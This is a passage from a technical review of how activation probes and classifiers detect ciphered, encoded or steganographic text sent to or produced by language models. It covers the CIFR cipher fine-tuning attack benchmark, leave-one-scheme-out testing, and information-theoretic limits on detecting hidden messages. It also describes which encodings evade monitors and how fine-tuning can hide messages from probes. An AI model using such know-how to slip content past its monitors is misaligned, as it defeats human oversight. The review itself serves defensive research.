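In another experiment, which is closer to a probe, they compared the model's activations for a name in plain English, such as "Sally Ride", with its activations during the ciphered reasoning. The similarity peaked where the model mentioned that name in ROT-13, most clearly around layer 20. A detector built from plain English can therefore respond to ciphered text in the same model.

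ROT-13 is an easy case because it is common online and maps letter by letter onto English. Fang and Marks also trained the model on ciphered copies of the original model's English reasoning, which may have led it to keep its English representations and translate them into the cipher at the end. They warn that a code a model develops on its own during training might not map as neatly onto English.

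Reading a message from activations also requires a model that understands the code. Current models understand common encodings. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), Claude, GPT and Gemini models recovered 86 or 87 of 87 Base64 messages and 53 to 55 of 56 hexadecimal messages. But Guo et al., in *All Code, No Thought*, found that models could translate ciphered text accurately but often reasoned poorly in it, except in well-known ciphers such as ROT-13.

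### How a linear probe works

Probes began as a research tool. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces them to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016, who used them to find out what information each layer of a network contains. Researchers later turned them into safety monitors. If h is the list of activations at one layer and one token, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is the sigmoid function. The product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts only w and b and leaves the language model unchanged. In Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, h has 8,192 numbers, so the probe has 8,193 parameters. Probes are cheap because the model computes h anyway.

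Developers must choose which layer and which tokens a probe reads. Activations in the first layers mostly represent the individual tokens, while those in the last layers mostly represent the next token, which in a ciphered answer is ciphertext. The middle layers are therefore a natural place to look for meaning. Activations at the last token of a prompt can include information from all the earlier text, but a probe that reads only this token will miss anything the model hasn't carried forward to it.

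A probe with thousands of weights can fit a small dataset even when there is no pattern to learn. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) reports that probes for politically sensitive content could reach 100% accuracy, but so could probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. On a category of content left out of training, the probes trained on correct labels kept 91 to 100% accuracy, while the others fell to chance.

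### The CIFR benchmark

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., August 2025) introduced the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR), the most direct test of probes on ciphers. In a cipher-based fine-tuning attack, a customer uses a provider's fine-tuning service to train a model to answer harmful requests in a code that the provider's filters cannot decode. CIFR measures how well a provider can detect such requests without disturbing ordinary customers.

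Youstra and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.1 70B for each of seven ciphers, and more copies for harmless purposes such as general conversation and questions about proteins. They trained a single probe on activations from several of these models so that it would not depend on the peculiarities of one. The probe uses the last token's activations at layer 32 of 80. They chose this layer because it scored slightly higher than the others, but most middle layers worked about as well. Accuracy fell only near the beginning and end of the network.

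The probe's training data included four ciphers. ASCII replaces each character with its numeric code, Walnut50 and Walnut51 are scrambled alphabets, and StartSpeak hides a message in the first word of each line of a poem. The three held-out ciphers were Walnut52 (another scrambled alphabet), EndSpeak (like StartSpeak, but using the last word of each line) and a keyed Polybius square.

The benchmark compares the probe with three other monitors. The first is OpenAI's moderation API, a classifier for harmful text. The second is a 2024 Claude Sonnet model prompted to look for harmful content, including encoded content, and to answer "unsafe" if in doubt. The third is the fine-tuned model itself, given similar instructions. Of the three, only the fine-tuned model has learned the cipher, but an attacker could use the training data to make its answers unreliable.

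| Cipher | In probe's training? | Probe | Claude | Fine-tuned model | Moderation API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| StartSpeak | Yes | 1.000 | 0.458 | 0.874 | 0.000 |
| Walnut50 | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.000 |
| Walnut51 | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.000 |
| Walnut52 | No | 0.968 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.000 |
| EndSpeak | No | 0.993 | 0.807 | 0.885 | 0.002 |
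| Keyed Polybius | No | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.000 |

The figures are accuracies, which equal the true positive rate because every ciphered request in the benchmark is harmful. The moderation API caught almost none of them, like the content guards that Zhang and colleagues tested on Base64. Claude caught every request in the letter and number ciphers but missed many in the two poetry ciphers, where the text looks innocent. It may not have decoded any of the requests, since its instructions were to treat encoded harm as unsafe and to flag doubtful cases.

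The probe's advantage over Claude is therefore in the poetry ciphers, since it did slightly worse on Walnut52 and keyed Polybius. Youstra and colleagues say the probe's detection accuracy is over 99%, which matches its average of 99.4% over all seven ciphers, but its average on the three held-out ciphers is 98.5%.

The probe's accuracy was between 0.996 and 1.000 on the models fine-tuned for harmless purposes. The benchmark tests these models on harmful plain-English requests as well as harmless ones, so this accuracy doesn't measure false alarms alone. Youstra and colleagues describe the false positive rate as low to moderate.

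Youstra and colleagues also varied the probe's training data. A probe trained only on plain text had limited success on unfamiliar ciphers. Adding a single cipher family raised accuracy sharply, and adding further families raised it more gradually. They conclude that the probe learns a representation of harm that does not depend on the cipher.

### What the CIFR probe may be detecting

The design of the experiment allows other explanations. Youstra and colleagues trained the probe on harmful requests passed through cipher-trained models and on harmless requests passed through the other models. CIFR includes no harmless ciphered text because they did not define harmless use of a cipher-trained model. Every ciphered request in training was therefore harmful and passed through a cipher-trained model. A probe could score well by detecting the cipher, the harmful content or the cipher-trained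 model, but which of these it detected would change its results on requests that CIFR does not include.

| What the probe detects | Harmless ciphered request to a cipher-trained model | Harmless plain request to a cipher-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Encoding | Flagged | Not flagged |
| A cipher-trained model | Flagged | Flagged |

The improvement after adding the first cipher family to the training data does not rule out that the probe learned to detect encoding. Such a probe would improve in the same way, because plain text alone gives it no encoded examples to learn from.

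The probe's near-perfect accuracy on harmful plain-English requests to models without cipher training suggests that it doesn't detect only encoding or only cipher-trained models, since a probe that did either would miss those requests. But it could still have learned to flag any request that is harmful or encoded (the "positive if either" label rule), because one set of weights can respond to both signals.

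The probe also worked on three cipher-trained models that were left out of its training, so it had not just memorized individual models. However, all seven models had learned to answer harmful requests in a cipher, and this shared training may have changed their activations in similar ways.

Youstra and colleagues also found that the signal was spread across many directions in the activations. They removed the direction that the probe used, fitted a new probe to what remained, and repeated this 500 times. The probes performed almost as well for about the first 100 directions and stayed better than chance until around the 300th. They take this as a sign that the model represents harm in many ways at once. But the two groups of models were trained differently, and one received ciphertext while the other received plain English, so they could also differ in hundreds of ways unrelated to harm.

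To check whether the directions affect behavior, the researchers pushed the model's activations along them while it answered a plain-English request about hacking. A strong push could make the model comply. In the published examples for the first direction, this happened whether they pushed forward or backward, so the result may only show that any large disturbance weakens the model's refusals.

Probes trained on harmful and harmless requests may not learn to recognize harm itself. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were at least 98% accurate on new examples from the same datasets but caught only 0 to 43% of harmful requests from two other datasets. They then replaced the harmful part of each request with something innocent and kept the phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63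 to 92% of these harmless requests, but rewording the requests removed most of the false alarms. The probes had learned how harmful requests are usually phrased, and a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did almost as well on the original datasets.

CIFR has a similar weakness, because its harmful requests come from collections written for safety research and its harmless ones come from quite different sources. A model that decodes a cipher also recovers the phrasing, so a probe could recognize the style of a harmful request even when the request is enciphered.

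Each of the three held-out ciphers also closely resembles a cipher in the training data. Walnut52 differs from two of the training ciphers only in its key, and EndSpeak differs from StartSpeak only in the position of the hidden word. Keyed Polybius, which Youstra and colleagues present as an unseen family, is a substitution cipher that replaces each letter with a fixed number, as ASCII does. CIFR therefore provides little evidence about ciphers that work differently, for example by reordering letters.

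### Probes trained without the test ciphers

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* reports an experiment without most of these problems. Its main purpose was to reduce false alarms in harmless conversations that contain alarming biological or chemical terms. Its probe reads every token instead of only the last one, and combines activations from all layers into one long list ψₜ for each token t. It computes a score for each token and averages it with those of the 15 tokens before it:

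zₜ = w · ψₜ + b

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

During training, the average of the eight highest window scores z̄ₜ determines the verdict on the whole conversation. Averaging is meant to require evidence from several places rather than one suspicious word. It only partly works, because neighboring windows overlap, so a single token with a very high score can raise all eight. A second term in the training loss therefore penalizes uneven scores in harmless conversations.

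The researchers trained the probe on biological-weapons conversations with the original Llama 3.1 8B, then tested it on five ciphers without retraining. They ran each test twice, first with the original model, which could not read the ciphers, and then with a version that had learned the cipher from ordinary conversations. The table gives the AUROC in both cases.

| Cipher | What it does | Before learning the cipher | After |
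|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII | Writes each character as a number | 0.613 | 0.980 |
| Fibonacci | Reorders the letters in each word | 0.620 | 0.988 |
| Keyed Polybius | Replaces letters with grid coordinates | 0.615 | 0.971 |
| Adjacent swap | Swaps neighboring letters | 0.642 | 0.989 |
| Walnut50 | Scrambles the alphabet | 0.615 | 0.987 |

On plain text the AUROC was 0.999. Three simpler probe designs showed the same pattern, with 0.57 to 0.67 before the model learned the cipher and 0.96 to 0.99 afterwards. The ciphers are also more varied than CIFR's in one respect, since two of them reorder letters. An adjacent swap turns the example sentence into `eFde hte act ta onno.`

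This is better evidence that a probe can detect content through a cipher, because the researchers appear to have enciphered both the harmful and the harmless texts and run them through the same model, so neither the encoding nor the model can explain the difference in scores. The low results before the model learned the ciphers support this reading. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) similarly reports AUROCs of 0.27 to 0.46 on ciphered text that models could not read, and 0.97 to 0.99 once they could.

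A probe on the model's activations fails on ciphers that the model cannot read. This failure matters less than it would for a separate filter, because a model that cannot understand a request can hardly answer it.

The high scores may partly reflect an easy test. Judging by the 0.999 on plain text, the cipher experiment seems to have used the study's main biology test set. That set contrasts attack prompts with everyday chats, so a probe could do well on it just by detecting biology. At the low false positive rates that a working filter needs, the probe did much worse on a harder plain-text set of harmless and harmful biology conversations. On a version of the AUROC that covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale, the Llama probe scored 0.960 on the main set and 0.683 on the harder one. The researchers did not report this measure for the ciphers.

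*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found much weaker transfer from plain to encoded text. A probe trained on plain requests scored between 0.618 and 0.811 at separating encoded harmful requests from encoded harmless ones when it had not seen the requests in any form. It separated them almost perfectly on four models when the test used encoded versions of the training requests, the same kind of overlap that inflated Zhang and colleagues' first result. Youstra and colleagues avoided this overlap by using different prompts for training and testing.

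### Why training on plain text gave different results

Youstra and colleagues needed ciphers in the training data to get good results, while the segment-level probe worked well without training on any of the five test ciphers. The studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but their different measures of success alone could explain the different results.

CIFR reports accuracy, which depends on a threshold, while the segment-level study reports AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a probe trained on plain text gives harmful requests a score of 0.9 and harmless ones 0.1, and enciphering lowers these scores to 0.4 and 0.05. Every harmful request still scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUROC is 1. But at a threshold of 0.5, the probe misses every ciphered harmful request, so its accuracy on a test that contains only those requests is 0. Adding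 ciphers to the training data could fix this by raising the scores, even if the probe could already tell harmful from harmless ciphertext. CIFR cannot show whether this happened because it includes no harmless ciphertext.

The training data may also matter. The segment-level probe was not trained on the five test ciphers, but its training set did include some obfuscated text, in the form of the scattered requests and disguised answers that Cunningham and colleagues studied. The CIFR probe trained on plain text had no such examples.

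The models also learned their ciphers differently. In the segment-level study, Llama learned each cipher from ordinary conversations, which may have left its representation of harm unchanged. The CIFR models also learned to comply with harmful requests, which could have altered the activations that a plain-text probe relies on. A probe trained on some of these models could adjust to that change. Finally, the CIFR probe reads one token at one layer, while the segment-level probe reads every token at all layers and so has more chances to detect a familiar signal.

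Researchers could test this directly by running harmless ciphered requests through the CIFR models and reporting both the AUROC and the accuracy at a threshold chosen on plain text.

### Codes taught in the prompt and attackers who adapt

The strongest probe results come from models that learned a cipher through fine-tuning. A chatbot user usually has to rely on codes the model can already read or explain a new one in the prompt. In a pilot with only eight prompts, Frank tested a cipher taught in the prompt. Through the middle layers, a probe trained on plain text gave the ciphered requests about the same scores as harmless ones. Eight prompts are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result suggests that the high scores may not carry over to ordinary chats. More capable models may represent such codes better.

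A probe trained to detect encoding instead of harm might avoid part of this problem. The model would not need to understand the code, since its activations may reflect an unusual sequence of tokens even when they don't capture the meaning. Neither CIFR nor the segment-level study tested such a probe.

Neither study tested attackers who adapt to the probe. Someone who can fine-tune the model may be able to change the activations that the probe reads. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) found that fine-tuning can hide steganographic messages from a probe, though testing the model on a different kind of text restored detection. An attacker who can only write prompts has a harder task, but can still vary a prompt until the probe no longer flags it.

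A provider can also look for the attack in the training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses a cipher-trained model to find plain-language prompts that have roughly the same effect as the ciphered training examples. These prompts often stated the harmful instructions outright, in words that an ordinary content filter could flag.

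## Detection of encoding schemes absent from training

No training set can contain every encoding scheme, because anyone can invent a new one. A classifier that has learned the features of its training schemes, such as the mixture of capitals and digits in Base64, detects a new scheme only if its output shares those features. A classifier that has learned to flag any text unlike natural language can detect schemes invented after its training, but it also flags unusual ordinary text and misses encodings that resemble natural language.

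Most statistical filters draw a boundary between plain text and everything else. Zychlinski and Kainan, for example, separated plain English from five quite different encodings with a single threshold on characters per token. A trained classifier could learn such a boundary or only the signatures of the schemes in its training data, and it could achieve high accuracy on those schemes either way. In *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024), a classifier for colored images of digits was trained with only blue anomalies. It apparently learned to treat blue as abnormal, and it did not generalize to anomalies in other colors.

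### A two-feature example

Suppose a classifier receives only two numbers for each text. The number u is the share of capitals and digits among all characters except spaces. The number r is the share of letters that are uncommon in English (j, k, q, v, w, x and z). `Feed the cat at noon.` has one capital among 17 characters and no uncommon letters, so u is 0.06 and r is 0. The Base64 version has 21 capitals and digits among 28 characters, and three of its 21 letters are uncommon, so u is 0.75 and r is 0.14.

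The classifier separates positive from negative examples with the straight line that leaves the widest margin, as a support vector machine does. If the training set consists of just these two texts, the classifier flags a text when

u + 0.21r > 0.42

The classifier has learned a signature of Base64, so it misses the Caesar version, `Ihhg wkh fdw dw qrrq.`, which scores only 0.14 although more than a third of its letters are uncommon. It would score only 0.27 even if all its letters were uncommon.

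Now the developer adds one substitution cipher to the training set, `Jqqb paq rmp mp syys.`, with the label "encoded". Its u is 0.06 and its r is 0.25. The line with the widest margin changes direction, and the classifier flags a text when

0.16u + r > 0.13

The Caesar version now scores 0.38, and the classifier flags it without having seen a Caesar shift in training.

| Form | u | r | Trained on Base64 | Trained on Base64 and substitution |
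|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 0.06 | 0 | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Base64 | 0.75 | 0.14 | Flagged | Flagged |
| Random letter substitution | 0.06 | 0.25 | Missed | Flagged |
| Caesar shift of 3 | 0.06 | 0.38 | Missed | Flagged |
| Leetspeak | 0.65 | 0 | Flagged | Missed |
| Reversed order | 0.06 | 0 | Missed | Missed |

The classifier trained on Base64 alone also detects leetspeak, which is full of digits. After the developer adds the substitution cipher to the training data, the classifier misses leetspeak, because uncommon letters are nearly enough to separate all the training texts and capitals and digits lose most of their weight. A rule that flagged text with either many uncommon letters or many capitals and digits would detect both the cipher and leetspeak, but training on these three texts does not favor that rule.

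Neither classifier can detect reversed text, whatever the developer adds to the training set, because reversal leaves both numbers unchanged. The second classifier's success with the Caesar shift depends partly on the key. About 3% of random substitution keys turn this sentence into text with no uncommon letters. The classifier would also flag the Polish sentence `Nakarm kota w południe.`, because k and w are common in Polish.

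### New keys for a known cipher

A new key is the easiest of the four degrees of novelty to prepare for, because a program can draw a fresh key for every training text. If there are too few keys, the classifier may memorize them, as Bruton and colleagues' decipherment networks did with their single pool of keys.

A decoding experiment gives an idea of how many training keys a network may need. In *ALICE*, Shen and Smith (2025) trained a Transformer with 85 million parameters to solve substitution ciphers. The model received enciphered English quotations, with spaces and punctuation intact, and had to produce the original text without the key. The researchers drew the training keys from pools of between 10 and 10,000 keys, kept the number of training examples the same, and tested each version of the model on keys drawn from all 26! possibilities.

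The model accurately solved ciphers with unseen keys after training on 1,500 keys, but not after training on 1,000. The 1,500 keys are about 4 × 10⁻²⁴ of all possible keys, so the model must have learned a general method. Models trained on fewer keys reached a low error on their training texts much faster, which suggests they memorized the keys. With 750 or 1,000 keys, accuracy on new keys was high early in training, then fell and only partly recovered, so a developer who checked such a model at the wrong point in training could easily misjudge it.

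Decoding is harder than detection, so the figure of 1,500 keys is not a requirement for detectors. A decoder has to work out what each letter stands for, while a detector only has to distinguish the text's letter patterns from those of English. Shen and Smith's model often made five or more errors on texts of fewer than 30 characters, which generally do not contain enough information to determine the key. A detector can still recognize a short text such as `Jqqb paq rmp mp syys.` as encoded, even though more than one key fits it.

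The model's early layers mainly got the letter frequencies right, and words took shape only in later layers. This also suggests that detection needs fewer keys, since a detector could perhaps manage with the kind of information in the early layers, but the experiment did not test this. The exact number matters little to developers who generate their own training data, because they can add keys freely, but it matters more to someone using a published dataset with only one key per cipher.

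### New ciphers and new families

Results from neighboring fields suggest that a classifier is much better at detecting a new cipher when its training set includes others from the same family. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) trained a BERT classifier to detect jailbreaks, leaving one type out of training at a time. Detection was nearly perfect for three types in the same group, "privilege escalation", since related types remained in the training set. The more a type differed from the others, the less likely the classifier was to detect it. CIFR's high scores on unseen ciphers fit this pattern, because each of those ciphers had a close relative in training.

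Detectors can also catch attack families that were absent from training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector for attacks that try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. When the researchers left each of four attack families out of training in turn, the detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the missing family and flagged no harmless prompts. But all four families have the same goal, so their prompts may have had more in common than two unrelated ciphers do. Each test also included only about 1,000 harmless prompts, few enough that a detector with a false positive rate of 0.3% could flag none of them by chance.

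### Training on some anomalies to catch others

Research on anomaly detection offers a more general account of when familiar examples help with unfamiliar ones. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich started with a network f that sorts normal inputs into k classes, such as newsgroup posts into topics. An input counts as anomalous if the network is not confident about any class. Outlier exposure continues the network's training with a collection of outliers x′ that belong to none of the classes, and minimizes

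E[−log f_y(x)] + λ E[H(U; f(x′))]

The first term is the usual loss on normal inputs x with the correct class y. In the second term, H is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution U and the network's output. It is smallest when the network gives all k classes the same probability, so training pushes the output for outliers toward equal probabilities. The constant λ weights this term and was 1 in the text experiments.

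The outliers for these experiments were sentences from Wikipedia. Hendrycks and colleagues then tested the networks on anomalies from other text collections not used in training. The false positive rates in the table are at a threshold that detects 90% of the anomalies.

| Normal texts | False positive rate before | After | AUROC before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 42.4% | 4.9% | 0.827 | 0.977 |
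| Short questions | 43.5% | 0.8% | 0.821 | 0.993 |
| Movie reviews | 74.9% | 27.3% | 0.616 | 0.893 |

The method also improved detectors based on perplexity. With a language model that predicts whole words, the false positive rate at 90% detection fell from 48.5% to about 1%. With a model that predicts single characters, it fell only from 99.0% to 89.4%.

The anomalies in these tests were not ciphers, so the numbers do not carry over to encoding classifiers. A classifier trained on labeled ciphers already learns in a similar way, so the more useful finding is that the variety of outliers mattered more than their quantity. An image classifier scored 78.5% on a combined measure of precision and recall when exposed to ten classes of outlier images, 85.1% with 30 classes, and 85.3% with 50. Cutting one collection from 80 million outlier images to 50,000 made almost no difference. A developer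 of an encoding classifier should therefore expect more from a few thousand texts in each of 30 schemes than from a million texts in Base64.

When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier using images distorted with noise as outliers, it quickly memorized the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other outliers. A text classifier fails in the same way if it learns the signature of Base64 and gets no better at detecting other encodings.

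Outliers also worked better in the text experiments when the researchers processed them to resemble the normal texts more closely. Otherwise, the network could distinguish the two by an easy cue without learning anything more general. In encoded text, such cues include length and missing spaces.

### When extra training examples make detection worse

Adding anomalies to a training set can reduce the detection of other anomalies, as happened to leetspeak in the two-feature example. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, studied this effect by training pairs of detectors. One detector in each pair learned only from normal data. The other also learned from one labeled class of anomalies. The researchers set both thresholds for the same false positive rate and compared the true positive rates on each class of anomaly. They call the difference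 the relative scoring bias:

ξ = TPR(normal data and labeled anomalies) − TPR(normal data only)

A positive ξ means that the labeled anomalies improved detection of that class, and a negative ξ means that they made it worse.

The outcome depended on how closely the training anomalies resembled normal data. In a dataset on the use and misuse of the cellular radio spectrum, training on a kind of misuse that looked much like normal use raised detection of that kind and a close variant from almost zero to over 93%. It also reduced detection of two quite different kinds by more than 50%. Training on one of those different kinds instead hardly changed detection.

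A dataset of clothing images gave similar results. With tops as the normal class, training on shirts improved detection of pullovers but in some cases significantly reduced detection of dissimilar items such as boots. Training on sneakers, which look nothing like tops, raised detection of sneakers, sandals, boots and bags to 80% or more and left detection of the other classes roughly unchanged. Training on both shirts and sneakers improved detection overall but still made it worse for trousers.

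Ye and colleagues suggest that anomalies close to normal data force larger changes in the scoring function, with uneven effects elsewhere. This happens in the two-feature example, where the substitution cipher is much closer to plain English than Base64 is (a distance of 0.25 compared with 0.71), and adding it changed the direction of the line almost completely.

This seems to conflict with Hendrycks and colleagues' advice to use outliers that resemble normal data. But their outliers came from large, varied collections, while Ye and colleagues mostly used a single class. Hendrycks and colleagues also saw a mild form of the same problem when giving the most difficult outliers more weight improved detection of the hardest anomalies but slightly worsened detection of plain noise. The two studies support training on both light obfuscation, such as leetspeak, and schemes that look nothing like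 English. Since even the mixture of shirts and sneakers reduced detection of trousers, a developer who adds a scheme also has to retest the classifier on all the others.

### The leave-one-scheme-out test

When a developer splits the encoding schemes once into training and held-out sets, the test result depends heavily on which schemes are held out. Leave-one-scheme-out testing removes this dependence by holding out each scheme in turn. With K schemes, the developer trains K classifiers, each on all the schemes except one, and measures the share of texts in the omitted scheme that each classifier flags. The developer can then train the final classifier on all K schemes and use the K results to estimate how often it will flag text in a new scheme.

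A similar test shows that ordinary testing can overstate how well a classifier handles unfamiliar data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish harmless from malicious prompts, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it. Across the four models in the main experiment, the gap ranged from 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

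Much of the difference arose because most of the datasets were entirely harmless or entirely malicious, so a probe could do well by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier could identify the dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Fomin tried several standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and balancing the classes, but none eliminated the difference.

Fomin also proposes a way to find such shortcuts, which would work for encoding schemes too. Let w_j be the weight of feature j in a classifier trained on everything, and w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is missing. The retention of the feature is

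r_j = minᵢ w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w_j

A retention value near 1 means that the feature is useful whichever dataset is left out, while a value near 0 or below means that it depends on one particular dataset. If encoding schemes were left out instead of datasets, low retention would indicate that a feature is specific to one scheme. In the two-feature example, removing Base64 from the training set reduces the weight on capitals and digits to zero.

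Leaving out one scheme is not an adequate test if a similar scheme remains in the training data. A classifier trained on a keyed alphabet will easily detect a Caesar shift. Developers should therefore repeat the test with whole families left out. With 25 schemes in eight families, the two tests take 33 training runs, one for each scheme and one for each family, which is practical for a small classifier.

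A sound report gives the true positive rate for each held-out scheme at a stated false positive rate, because an average can hide a complete failure. If a classifier catches every message in 24 of 25 schemes and none in the other, its average is 96%, but an attacker who finds that scheme evades detection every time. The 95% block rate of constitutional classifiers on held-out attacks is also an average, with no breakdown by cipher.

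The threshold must also come from data outside the test set. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, removed duplicates and any overlap between the prompts used to set thresholds and those used for testing.

The same study found that one published collection of attacks paired a single harmful request with many different suffixes, so a detector could have caught all of them by recognizing the request. The researchers built a replacement with 850 different requests and also tested those requests without the suffixes. The equivalent test for encoded text is to encode many different source texts and also run the classifier on the plain originals. If it flags the originals too, it is responding to their subject or style.

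The number of held-out schemes limits what a test can show, however many texts it includes. If a classifier catches all of five held-out schemes, up to 45% of similar schemes could still defeat it, at the 95% confidence level. If it catches all of 20, the limit falls to 14%. Both figures assume that future schemes are drawn at random from the same population as the tested ones. Attackers choose their schemes deliberately, so the true risk may be higher.

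### Combined schemes and near-clean text

Little direct evidence exists on how well classifiers detect combinations of known schemes. In simple cases, they can detect the text from its outer layer alone. The Base64 version of the Caesar text has a u of 0.61 and an r of 0.13, and both classifiers in the two-feature example flag it. Combinations of light changes may be harder to detect because they leave most of the text normal.

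Mashaido and Das (2026), in *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, generated 10,000 clean sentences from templates and 10,000 obfuscated ones using random mixtures of look-alike letters from other alphabets, invisible characters, emojis and fragments of instructions. Two more classes had instructions added before or after a clean sentence. Three versions of BERT learned to distinguish the four classes with 99.3 or 99.4% accuracy.

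Mashaido and Das then examined the embeddings of one version, DistilBERT. An embedding is the list of numbers a network uses to represent a text, and similar texts usually have embeddings that are close together. The embeddings of two clean sentences were 1.71 apart on average, while those of a clean and an obfuscated sentence were 24.34 apart. But the closest clean and obfuscated pair was only 1.02 apart, so some obfuscated sentences had merged with the clean ones. They call this "latent embedding collapse" and argue that a classifier can be fragile despite its high accuracy.

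The published distances are consistent with roughly 4% of the obfuscated sentences lying among the clean ones and the rest lying far away. If DistilBERT mislabeled all of that 4%, its accuracy over the four equal classes would be about 99%, close to the reported 99.3%. The merged sentences may therefore be mostly ordinary errors, perhaps on sentences that the random process barely changed, although Mashaido and Das describe them as correctly classified.

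The experiment does not measure generalization, because the training and test sets used the same mixture of changes. It does show that the distance between clean and obfuscated embeddings is worth reporting for each held-out scheme. If all of a scheme's embeddings fall among those of clean texts, retraining on a few more examples of other schemes is unlikely to be enough to detect it.

### Encodings that look like ordinary text

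A detector that flags text outside the boundary of natural language will miss encoded text that falls inside it. *Trojan-Speak* found that encoded outputs made to resemble ordinary data passed several safety classifiers. Schulz and colleagues also found that language models readily learn to conceal a given message in fluent prose.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P_c‖P_s) between the distributions of ordinary texts and texts with hidden messages limits how well any detector can tell them apart. A small divergence limits detection even if it is not zero. Cachin proposed this measure in 1998 and, as *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024) explains, treated detection as a hypothesis test.

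The limit follows from a general fact about information. A detector reduces a text to a yes or a no, and processing data cannot increase the divergence between two distributions. The divergence between the detector's answers on ordinary texts and on texts with hidden messages is therefore at most D(P_c‖P_s). If f is the detector's false positive rate and t its true positive rate, then

f log(f/t) + (1 − f) log((1 − f)/(1 − t)) ≤ D(P_c‖P_s)

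*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) defines perfect security as zero divergence, in which case t must equal f. As the divergence approaches zero, t approaches f, and the detector's advantage over chance disappears.

Long texts are harder to disguise because small differences add up. Suppose each token adds 0.001 to the divergence, measured with natural logarithms. The table shows the highest true positive rate the inequality allows at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

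| Length of text | Divergence | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.01 | 1.4% |
| 100 tokens | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000 tokens | 1 | 64% |

The same addition applies to separate messages from one sender if they are independent. An operator who assesses a user's last hundred answers together can therefore detect a code that cannot be detected in any one of them.

Cachin also defined weaker kinds of security. According to *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, a system is ε-secure if the divergence is below a small number ε. For long sequences, he required only that the divergence divided by the length approach zero. A code can meet this second condition and still become easy to detect. If the divergence per token shrinks as 1/√N in a text of N tokens, the total grows without limit, as √N.

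These limits apply even to an ideal detector that knows both distributions exactly. Real detectors have limited computing power, and *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* describes a separate definition of security for them. Under this definition, a code is secure if no detector that runs in a practical amount of time can do more than negligibly better than guessing. A secure code in this sense can be undetectable in practice even when the two distributions are not identical.

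Trained detectors can miss hidden messages even when the encoding scheme was in their training data. Dimgba and Williams included all their schemes in the training data, but their detector still missed nearly all the synonym-coded messages at its strict threshold. It caught all 104 messages written in invisible Unicode characters because a simple scanner looks for those characters. A separate classifier trained only to recognize synonym coding had an AUROC of 0.738, hardly better than the shared detector's 0.725. Synonym coding therefore probably leaves little evidence in the features the detector used, and more training on the same features would be unlikely to help much.

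### What the prompt and the activations add

Cachin's limit depends on what the observer can see. Extra information can increase the divergence between ordinary and coded conversations but can never reduce it. Exchange classifiers read the prompt because it can reveal the code. The prompt also narrows the range of ordinary answers. For example, a paragraph about herons that looks ordinary by itself is odd as an answer to a question about tax law.

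Access to the prompt helps a detector much less when the sender and receiver agree on a code outside the conversation. Dimgba and Williams' detector had access to the prompt, and one of its features measured whether the answer addressed it. But the synonym-coded answers did address their prompts, and the conversation did not contain the key to the code.

Activations can help detect an unfamiliar encoding scheme if the model itself does the encoding. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) studied models that an attacker had fine-tuned to hide secrets in their answers. It argues that such models can hide large amounts of information while the perplexity and divergence of their text stay within the range that ordinary fine-tuning produces. But linear probes recovered the secrets from the final layers of these models much more accurately than from those of the original models.

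An unmodified model computes its activations from the prompt and the text so far, so the activations add no information, though they can make existing information easier for a simple classifier to use. A model fine-tuned to encode messages also has the code in its weights, and its activations can reveal it. If separate software hides the message by steering the random choice of tokens, the model may never process the message, and a probe on its activations has little to detect. Probes may also fail when the model does the encoding, since *Now You (Still) See Me* trained models to hide messages from probes.

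## Trained classifiers compared with statistical signals, and the cost of false alarms

Simple statistics detect several common encodings very well. The characters-per-token filter of Zychlinski and Kainan was right more than 99% of the time on Base64, binary, leetspeak, a Caesar shift and reversed text, which leaves a trained classifier little room to improve. Training could still help by catching schemes that a statistic cannot detect and by reducing false alarms on ordinary text. The false alarms may matter more, because encoded evasions are probably so rare that most of the people flagged by even a good filter are innocent.

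### The same cases side by side

The table compares three statistical signals with a classifier trained on encoded text. "Character counts" covers entropy and the index of coincidence. M marks entries based on measurements, and R marks entries inferred from how the method works but not directly tested.

| Case | Character counts | Perplexity | Characters per token | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
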